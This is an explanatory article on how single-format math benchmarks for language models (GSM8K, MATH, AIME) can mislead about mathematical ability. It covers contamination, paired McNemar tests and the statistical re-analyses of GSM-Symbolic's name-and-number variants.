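# Single-format and multi-format tests of mathematical ability in language models

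## What a score on one version of each problem can show

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it. If that text is a mathematical problem, the continuation is an attempted solution. Researchers measure how good these attempts are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model's score is the share of problems it gets right.

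A mathematical benchmark usually poses each problem once, with one wording, notation, layout and kind of answer. Together these make up the problem's format, and a benchmark with one format per problem is a single-format benchmark. People tend to read the score as a measure of mathematical ability, which is broader than success on those problems in that format. This reading often does little harm, but it misleads when the same mathematics in another format would have given a noticeably different result, and the single score can't show whether it would have.

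### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and kept roughly 1,000 of the problems for testing. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72. Solutions take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve every problem.

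MATH is a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They set 5,000 of the problems aside for testing. One of the easier problems gives someone a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs of marbles they can choose. The answer is seven, counting six mixed pairs and one all-yellow pair. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, while a computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored 40% on a small sample. Many later papers use MATH-500, a selection of 500 of the test problems.

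The Mathematical Association of America sets the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for students who did very well in earlier contests. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two exams a year, so a benchmark made from one year's AIME has 30 problems.

In all three cases a program marks the final answer and ignores the working. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues put each reference answer inside a box command in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, so that the program can look for a model's answer there. When the program compares the two answers, it ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Other setups use a sentence instead of the box. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next word, has the model end with a fixed phrase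 announcing its answer. A search pattern extracts whatever follows the phrase, and the program compares it with the reference, first as text and then as a number. The pattern as printed stops at the first full stop, so it would shorten a correct answer of 3.5 to 3.

*Skywork-Math* (2024) found that accuracy on MATH varied by up to 5% depending on which published rules were used to extract answers, while GSM8K's whole-number answers caused much less trouble. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich that runs models on new mathematics problems, used a parser to turn each answer into an algebraic expression, a language model to check the parser, and a human to review the disagreements (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). The parser became less reliable as the problems got harder. Since August 2026 a language model has compared the answers on the project's final-answer questions,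 and on past responses it agreed with the known verdict 99.65% of the time, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026).

None of the three benchmarks separates the best current models any more. Balunovic and colleagues already called GSM8K and MATH largely saturated in 2025. Vals AI's *AIME* page from April 2026 lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without MATH-500 scores, though it adds that a developer can leave out a score for reasons other than saturation. The three benchmarks still matter because many tests of format take their problems from them.

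### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as personality directly, as they can height. Mathematical ability in a language model cannot be measured directly either. A benchmark score is evidence about that ability, and construct validity concerns how good the evidence is.

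Benchmark makers do not often check whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They found that 53.4% offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching of answers.

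These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a review of conference papers misses benchmarks that companies release on their own. The reviewers also didn't record whether a benchmark poses the same item in several forms, so the review can't show how many do. But Bean and colleagues do recommend the practice. They argue that human exams rarely repeat a question in different phrasings, while language models are known to react to small changes in a prompt. In a worked example, they judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics and suggest adding reworded questions. They are more doubtful of claims that it measures logical reasoning.

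A standard way to check construct validity is to see whether different tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as its example. If tests such as MATH and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate across models, and more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 80% between AIME and two university-run competitions. That is encouraging, but all three competitions ask for a short final answer. Skill at producing short final answers would raise the correlation just as much as mathematical ability would, and we can't distinguish the two by comparing tests that share a format.

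### What can change, and what stays the same

Telling them apart requires changing the format without changing the mathematics, which is difficult. A variant is a changed version of a problem. An equivalent variant keeps the mathematical content and the answer and changes only the presentation. The problem about Natalia's clips can illustrate the main kinds of change.

| What changes | The clip problem afterwards | Equivalent? |
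|---|---|---|
| Wording | "April brought Natalia 48 clip sales, May half that. What was the total?" | Yes, if the rewording is faithful |
| Numbers | 86 friends in place of 48 | No: same method, but the answer is now 129 |
| Notation | "0.5 times as many" in place of "half as many" | Yes |
| Text layout | The original words in reverse order, with a note saying so | Yes in content, but the reader must first restore the text |
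| Answer type | Choose from 24, 60, 72 and 96 | Not strictly: the sum is the same, but the options give information away |
| Task | Decide whether a pupil's worked solution is right | No |

The "yes" entries need careful reading. In the original problem, the reader has to assume that each friend bought one clip. The rewording in the table gives the number of sales as 48, which removes that assumption and makes the problem slightly clearer. A change of notation can also remove too much of the difficulty. Writing the problem as "find x + x/2 for x = 48" keeps the answer at 72 but leaves nothing to interpret, and Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty of GSM8K partly to interpreting the question.

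Changing numbers is the riskiest of the small edits. If Natalia sells clips to 47 friends in April and half as many in May, she sells 23.5 clips in May. Even when the new numbers make sense, they may make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score could reflect weak arithmetic rather than the change in format. These risks apply to GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test that generates new versions of GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. Changing the task, for example to judging a solution, tests a related ability. The comparison can still be worth making, provided nobody describes the two tasks as the same problem in different formats.

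### How one format can inflate a score

A model may answer a problem from memory if its training data contained that problem or a near copy, which is known as contamination. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a while, with their scores on the new AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10–20% better on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, and one small model, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition, as one would expect if online exposure was the cause.

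Other evidence of the same kind is weaker than it looks. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and found that it gave the right answer in 6.6% of the cases where it never finished its reasoning. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model's training data ended, it gave no right answers in the unfinished cases. The paper attributes the difference to partial memorisation of answers. That may be right, but the model left only 19 of the 30 new problems unfinished. At a rate of 6.6%, one would expect about one right answer among 19, and none at all roughly a quarter of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

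Contamination inflates scores on one format in particular only to the extent that the model's memory of a problem is tied to its wording. A model that has seen a problem often enough may recognise a paraphrase and recall the same answer, in which case its score won't drop on an equivalent variant. Stable scores across rewordings therefore don't show that a benchmark is free of contamination. Balunovic and colleagues argue that altered problems in general reduce contamination without removing it, because they rely on the same reasoning patterns as the originals. They use new competitions instead, but this doesn't rule out contamination either, since they found similar versions of 8 of the AIME 2025 problems already online.

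A format can also reward guessing. With four options per question, a model that can solve 60 problems out of 100 and picks at random on the other 40 will score about 70. Blind guessing almost never works on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but educated guessing is more likely to succeed. MAA (2008) states that there is neither partial credit nor a penalty for wrong answers, and a solver who spots a pattern in the first few cases, or manages a computer-like search on paper, earns the same mark as one who has an argument. Cobbe and colleagues saw a version of this on GSM8K, where some solutions reached the correct number through flawed reasoning. The problem remains with the strongest models. When Dekoninck and colleagues looked at GPT-6 Astra's 13 wrong answers to a set of research-level questions, they found that the model had labelled all 13 as guesses. Final-answer marking would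 have given full credit to any guess that happened to be right.

Even without leaks or guessing, a test's format can be easier than the range of forms the claim covers. Students take AIME without calculators, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A score on such problems is a poor predictor of performance on problems with numbers that make the arithmetic harder. The test is still valid for AIME problems, but its result does not establish skill at algebra and number theory regardless of the numbers used.

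### Bias can run in both directions

It helps to put a number on all this. Choose a set of formats that the claim is supposed to cover, and measure accuracy in each. Then:

bias of a format = accuracy in that format − mean accuracy over the stated set

Suppose a model scores 84% in format A, 78% in B, 75% in C and 71% in D. The mean is 77%, so a benchmark that uses only A overstates the model's accuracy across the four formats by 7 percentage points, and one that uses only D understates it by 6. These biases depend on which formats are included. Without D, the bias of A falls to 5 points, although the model has not changed. Adding a sufficiently awkward format can make the bias large, so the choice of formats has to follow from the claim being tested. If the claim is about school word problems in ordinary English, the mean should not include scores on reversed text.

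The biases over any set of formats also add up to zero, because each is measured from the set's mean accuracy. Unless all the accuracies are equal, at least one format must understate the model's mean accuracy across the set.

Real cases of understatement are easy to find. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (small by present standards) to write out its solution before answering, and it solved 20.6% of GSM8K. When they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%. If the set contains just these two formats, the answer-only format has a bias of −7.7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two versions were also trained differently. Writing out steps first can also lower scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with their models on MATH in the same year.

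Marking can also lower a score. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), includes a model's solution to a problem about planting flowers. Every step is sound and leads to 5, but the model gives 6 as its final answer and gets no credit. Dekoninck and colleagues report that prompts, limits on tools and connection failures can substantially change measured performance. Before publishing, they investigate any disagreement between their figures and a developer's.

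### Two scores of 80 and the problems behind them

Format can affect which problems a model solves even when the bias is zero. For example, a hypothetical model given 100 problems, each in two equivalent formats, might solve 80 in format A and 80 in format B, but only 65 in both.

| | Solved in B | Not solved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in A | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Not solved in A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
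| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The format gap, meaning the difference in accuracy between the two formats, is zero. So is the bias of either one. Yet behind each score of 80 are 15 problems that the model solved in that format and failed in the other, and a single-format benchmark would count them as ordinary successes. The all-variants-correct score, which is the share of problems a model solves in every version given, is 65%. (Some test designers call the 65 the robust part of the score and the 15 the fragile part.)

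Two scores of 80 out of 100 could overlap on anywhere from 60 to 80 problems. If success in A were unrelated to success in B, the expected overlap would be 80% of 80%, or 64 problems. This model's overlap is 65, so solving a problem in one format barely helps predict whether it will solve the same problem in the other. It solves in B 81% of the problems it solved in A and 75% of those it didn't.

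Randomness could also produce the same table. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a model with an 80% chance of solving every problem would produce an overlap of about 64 between two runs in the *same* format. Only repeated runs within a format can show how much of the 15 is due to the change of format. The all-variants-correct score needs the same caution because it falls as variants are added. With five versions of each problem, the same model would score about 33%.

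If a model does very well in both formats, few of its successes can depend on format A, because every problem it solves only in A is one it fails in B. With a score of 98% in both, at most 2 problems in 100 can be such successes. Establishing this requires testing the model in B, since a score of 98% in A alone puts no limit on how much lower it might score in B.

The table above is what a paired comparison works with. It sets two formats side by side on the same problems and counts those that the model solved in one and not in the other. The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and is common in medicine, where the pairs are often patients before and after a treatment. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of success is the same in both conditions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*,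 give the basic form. Write b for the number of problems solved only in A and c for the number solved only in B. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's test leaves out problems with the same result in both formats, because they don't show which format is easier. If the formats are equally hard, each remaining problem is like a fair coin toss, and z should be near zero. In the example, b and c are both 15, so z is exactly 0 and the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1. The test correctly finds no evidence that one format is easier, and the result would be the same with 1 problem on each side instead of 15. It measures only how uneven the split is and does not detect instability that runs equally in both directions, so the two counts belong next to the p-value.

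Pairing the results by problem matters when the scores differ. Suppose the model scores 80% in format A and 70% in format B. If it solved 20 problems only in A and 10 only in B, the p-value is about 0.07, and the gap could well be due to chance. If it solved 12 only in A and 2 only in B, the gap is still 10 points, but the p-value is about 0.007. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which of these results occurred. Both p-values come from the "mid-p" version of the test, a small correction that Fagerland and colleagues recommend because the exact version is too cautious. They calculated the mid-p version's false-alarm rate in 9,595 situations, and it never exceeded the intended 5%.

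## School problems with new names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

A paired comparison needs at least two versions of every problem, and a quick way to get them is to keep a problem's story and change its names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) did this with 100 problems picked at random from the GSM8K test set. People still cite the paper as evidence that language models don't really reason, but that evidence looks much weaker now that other researchers have re-analysed the results and rerun parts of the experiment.

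### One template, worked by hand

Mirzadeh and colleagues made each problem into a template by replacing its names, objects and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a list or range of allowed values and added conditions to make sure that the answer makes sense. They print one example in full. In the original problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has just bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls came in the tube? The first three amounts add up to 48, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

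In the template, Sophie can have any name from a list, and the nephew can become a cousin or a brother. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings each range from 5 to 100, the number of balls from 85 to 200, and the total from 100 to 500. The only condition is that the four amounts add up to the total.

In one of the resulting variants, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and her total is 238. The solution takes the same steps: 71 + 47 + 30 = 148, and 238 − 148 = 90. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) prints the reply of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, to this variant. The model added the three amounts and got 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from that to get −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. It made an arithmetic mistake and then subtracted in the wrong order, but marking only the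 final answer doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each template, for a total of 5,000 problems, or 50 sets of 100. They read ten random variants per template and rechecked any variant that fewer than two models solved. Changing the numbers also changes the answers, so these are not equivalent variants.

### What 25 models scored in 2024

The researchers tested 25 models on the original problems and the 50 variant sets. They began every prompt with eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step working. All but two of the models always chose the most likely next word, so random word choice does not explain why their scores differed between sets. The other two were OpenAI models whose settings the researchers couldn't control.

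Scores varied considerably between variant sets. Gemma2-9B, a Google model that anyone can download and run, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the difference was about 15 points. The researchers also counted 21 of the 25 models as doing better on the original questions than their scores on the variants would predict, and suggested contamination as one explanation. The size of the drop varied by model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o going from 95.0% on the originals to an average of 94.9% on the variants, and Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%.

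For some models the researchers also changed the names and the numbers separately. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the sets.

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
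| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names did not lower scores on average. Five of the six models scored slightly higher than on the originals, and the sixth lost 0.6 points. Only this column keeps the mathematics the same, so it is the closest GSM-Symbolic comes to testing format, and it shows almost no format gap. As with any rewording, this doesn't rule out memorisation. Most of the falls came when the numbers changed. Four of the six models lost roughly another 3 to 6.5 points when the names changed as well, even though new names alone had not lowered their scores.

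Some results for individual models look wrong. In the full results, five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-trained versions. Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct both have 74.6 ± 2.94, although they scored 61 and 74 on the originals. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it both have 25.6 ± 3.25, after scoring 50 and 33. A copying error seems the most likely explanation. It would account for the largest fall (24.4 points, for Gemma-7b) and the largest rise (13.6 points, for Llama3-8b). When Długosz and colleagues ran these two models themselves, Gemma-7b fell by 0.3 points and Llama3-8b fell by 7.6.

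### Longer problems and an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. A second takes 25% off any bill over $10, and the call costs $18. Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one added clause and to 41.8% with two. GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 93.9% and then to 88.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, stayed above its original score of 92.7%, with 95.4% on one added clause and 94.0% on two.

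The researchers saw the accelerating falls in scores as a sign that models were matching patterns, but harder problems should produce lower scores. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) adds that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish four steps without an error 81% of the time, but eight steps only 66% of the time, even if it understands both problems equally well.

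The most striking results came from a version that added an irrelevant clause to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems of this kind was lower than on the whole GSM8K test set by 17.5 points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o, and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini.

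Solved examples helped some models and not others. The researchers put eight solved variants of the same question, all without the extra clause, into the prompt. Llama3-8b-instruct went from 18.6% to 19.6%, while Mistral-7b-v0.1, which is weaker on ordinary GSM8K problems, went from 16.2% to 62.5%. The researchers call this notable but don't explain it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal. From all these results, they hypothesize in their abstract that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and that the models instead try to replicate steps from their training data. The paper's conclusion is more careful, and describes the models' reasoning as fragile and perhaps "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

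These results are now out of date. The newest of the 25 models are from 2024, and most of the others had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Even then, GPT-4o and o1-mini did about as well on the variants as on the originals.

### How much could be chance

The comparison uses only 100 original questions. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the variants, 82.1%, lies inside that interval. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found most of the drops statistically significant, because their test treated the score on the originals as exact. Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for chance variation in both scores. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, a drop for three, and a rise for one. Gemma-7b was among the three that dropped, and Llama3-8b was the one that rose. These are the two models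 with suspicious entries.

Ivanova and colleagues then analyzed the models together, using one from each family so that similar models wouldn't be counted several times. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They describe this as weak evidence of a general fall in performance.

They also argued that the spread between variant sets is unsurprising. If Gemma2-9b-it had an independent 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the observed 3.0. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this is the wrong baseline, because someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve practically every version of it, and someone who doesn't should fail them all. The spread would then be close to zero.

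Both sides have a point, and a short calculation shows how they fit together. Let p_t be the share of template t's variants that the model solves. If the draws are independent, then

variance of the score on a set = sum over all templates of p_t(1 − p_t)

A template that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to this sum. A standard deviation of 3.0 means a variance of 9. The model would have that variance if it always solved 61 templates, never solved 3, and solved the other 36 half the time, though many other patterns fit equally well. A spread smaller than that of 100 identical coin tosses can therefore come from a model that is erratic on a third of the templates or more. Długosz and colleagues had the answers to individual questions, and in their run the same model gave both right and wrong answers on 58 of the 100 templates. The largest model they ran, Gemma-2-27b-it,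 averaged 87.6% on the variants but gave consistent results on only 56 templates, so it solved every version of at most 56. A single arithmetic slip in a template's 51 versions is enough to exclude it from that count.

### Mixed models and the 2026 re-analysis

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the 25 models again, with the same prompt, on the originals and all 5,000 variants. All 20 are open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models for practical and economic reasons, and one Microsoft model because they couldn't run it on their hardware. They didn't test newer models or use the versions with added or irrelevant clauses.

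The 5,000 answers are not 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. A model that can't handle the toy problem may fail it 50 times over, which tells us a lot about the toy problem and very little about school mathematics. Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed model, a kind of statistical model that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u_t

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term u_t raises or lowers the probability for template t. It is called a random effect because the 100 templates stand in for a much larger population of possible problems. The quantity of interest is b, which measures the change from original to variant within the same template. People usually report it as an odds ratio, e to the power b, which equals 1 when the change makes no difference. For Phi-2 the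 odds ratio was 0.23, so if it had a 50% chance of solving an original, it would have about a 19% chance of solving a variant of that problem.

The researchers then used bootstrapping to find out how much b depends on which 100 problems happened to be in the test. They drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, so some templates came up several times and others not at all. They included the original and all the variants of each template drawn, and fitted the mixed model to the new data. They did this 2,000 times, leaving out the repetitions in which the fit failed. If b is negative in almost every repetition, the fall doesn't depend on a few unusual templates. The p-value is twice the share of repetitions in which b has the less common sign.

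The fall was significant at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. (The researchers first fitted the mixed model only once per language model, which gave two more significant results, but one of those two fits was faulty.) With 20 tests at this level, one false positive is expected even if no model's performance really fell. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

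The other 19 models did not necessarily do equally well on the originals and the variants. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and it fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The test isn't very sensitive because there is only one original per template. The smallest fall it flagged was 6.9 points, and it missed one of 7.1. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since they were all tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than the variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants.

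The mixed model also assumes that the difference between original and variant is equally large for every template. This is doubtful, because Phi-2's accuracy on the original and on its variants differed by more than 80 points for 9 of the 100 templates. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested a similar assumption, that a template is equally hard in every language, and found it false. How hard particular templates were in particular languages varied with a standard deviation of 0.92 on the log-odds scale, more than three times the standard deviation for differences between languages as a whole. Długosz and colleagues draw whole templates in their bootstrap, which gives some protection against this problem, but their fitted odds ratios still average over very different cases.

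### The variants contain larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic, so they chose ranges close to the original values. They acknowledged a slight increase but wrote that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". Their own toy template suggests otherwise. As Ivanova and colleagues noticed, it can't produce the problem it came from, because it requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, while Sophie's total is 62 and the answer is 14.

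Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the original problems and the variants. They found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means that for some cut-off value, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points smaller in the variants than in the originals. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

To see whether number size matters, they scored each problem by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Sophie's problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so it scores about 5.1. Valeria's contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, so it scores about 7.4. They then added this score to the mixed model and refitted it for the eight models with significant falls.

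Four of the eight models were less accurate on problems with larger numbers. For Phi-2, each additional unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so moving from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would by itself cut its odds almost in half. With number size taken into account, the fall in accuracy remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After correction for multiple tests, it was again significant only for Phi-2.

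Number size seems to explain more of the fall for some of the four models that dropped out than for others. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers seem to explain much of its fall. Gemma-2b's barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.49, so number size explains little of its fall. It lost significance mostly because it was already near the threshold. The score for number size is crude, as it ignores decimals, fractions and carrying.

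Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors an unlikely cause of the large falls on their hardest version. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference accumulates over several equations. For a solution with four, the chance of getting all of them right would drop from about 95.7% to 93.4%. That 2.3-point drop is a sizeable part of the model's fall, which was 7.9 points in their results and 3.4 in the rerun.

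Ivanova, Długosz and their colleagues argue that arithmetic slips shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. The distinction between the two matters less when interpreting a GSM8K score. A weak model's score on problems with small numbers overstates how well it will do on the same stories with larger numbers. This is partly because the problems with larger numbers are harder, which lowers people's scores too.

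### Other prompts and other ways to fail

Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompts, keeping the same eight example problems but rewriting their solutions. One prompt used plainer wording. Another laid out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The remaining two, one with that structure and one without, asked for a short Python program so that the computer did the arithmetic.

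Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in accuracy under any of the new prompts. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and on the variants for the five models for which the researchers offer a specific explanation.

| Model | Standard prompt | Plainer wording | Headings | Simple program | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 | Weak arithmetic |
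| Gemma-2b | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 | Patterns learnt in training |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 75.0 → 78.9 | Patterns learnt in training |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 | Trouble following a layout while solving |

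Phi-2 is the clearest case. When it wrote a program instead of calculating, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, and the drop in accuracy disappeared. It could evidently set up many problems whose arithmetic it couldn't do. The explanation for Llama-3-8B also has some support, because the model left many answers blank under the two prompts with rewritten prose solutions.

The other explanations are more speculative. One is that the headings help Gemma-2b keep track of quantities. But compared with the plainer wording, the headings raised its accuracy on the variants by less than 4 percentage points, while its accuracy on the originals dropped from 21% to 12%. The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the originals. Something similar happened to Mathstral-7B with the plainer wording. A new prompt can thus eliminate the fall in accuracy by removing the model's advantage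 on the originals, without making the model more robust. Długosz and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses and acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to formatting could also be responsible.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 randomly chosen GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. The model solved each pair in three ways: by reasoning step by step in words, by writing a single program, and by writing a program in steps, seeing the result of each step before writing the next.

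| Method | Originals | Variants | Fall in points | Right only on the original | Right only on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh had expected the single program to be the most robust method, but it was the least robust. The differences between the methods were not significant, however (p = 0.096), and they would be much smaller without one problem. In that problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the 60 he has just bought or all the cannoli in his house. Both program methods failed 9 of the problem's 11 variants, and reasoning in words failed 2.

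The fall under reasoning in words may be real. A McNemar test on 18 against 5 gives a mid-p value of about 0.007, but this overstates the evidence, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates and a few awkward templates could account for most of the 18. Kutakh also used the GSM-Symbolic variants unchanged, so larger numbers may explain part of the fall here too. The variants had been public for some months before the model's training data ended, and if Haiku 4.5 had seen some of them, the measured fall would be too small.

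A few of the remaining errors may come from the problems rather than the model. In one problem, Pat plants flowers that grow 12 inches wide and leaves 1.5 feet between them along a bed of 111 feet. Pat already has 17 flowers, and each new one costs $6. All three methods consistently gave about $162, which follows from allowing 2.5 feet per flower. The official answer is $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 and ignoring the width of the flowers. Kutakh counts this as a failure to understand the problem, but suggests giving such problems to people to check for ambiguity.

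### The irrelevant clause again

Ambiguity is a more serious problem for the version with irrelevant clauses. One example printed by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives the prices of 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the solver must find how much more the loaves cost if the buyers plan to give away 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The official answer ignores the donation. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, and a person might easily do the same, because the wording seems to call for it.

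*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how much this matters. Apple never released the original problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed large falls in accuracy, similar to those of 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. For example, it kept a clause offering a discount on orders of 50 or more, because the order was smaller, but rejected one that mentioned a different price from last month. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, the falls were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original experiment, so progress since 2024 can't fully explain why the falls were so small.

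The filter could have removed the difficulty. It kept only clauses that one language model classified as irrelevant, and these may be the ones that other language models can easily ignore. A second auditing model agreed with the first only loosely (a kappa of 0.32) and kept 36% of the clauses, compared with the first model's 12%, but the falls were indistinguishable from zero with its selection too. With 117 questions, a real fall of a few points could go undetected. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every error from 2024. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview wrongly took 10% off and answered $261.90.

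### What is left of the original claim

The narrower claim, that scores on the fixed GSM8K problems overstated the ability of many small models from 2024, holds up reasonably well. Nearly all of them did worse on the variants, typically by a few points. It is still unclear how much of the drop came from contamination and how much from larger numbers, and the split probably differs from model to model.

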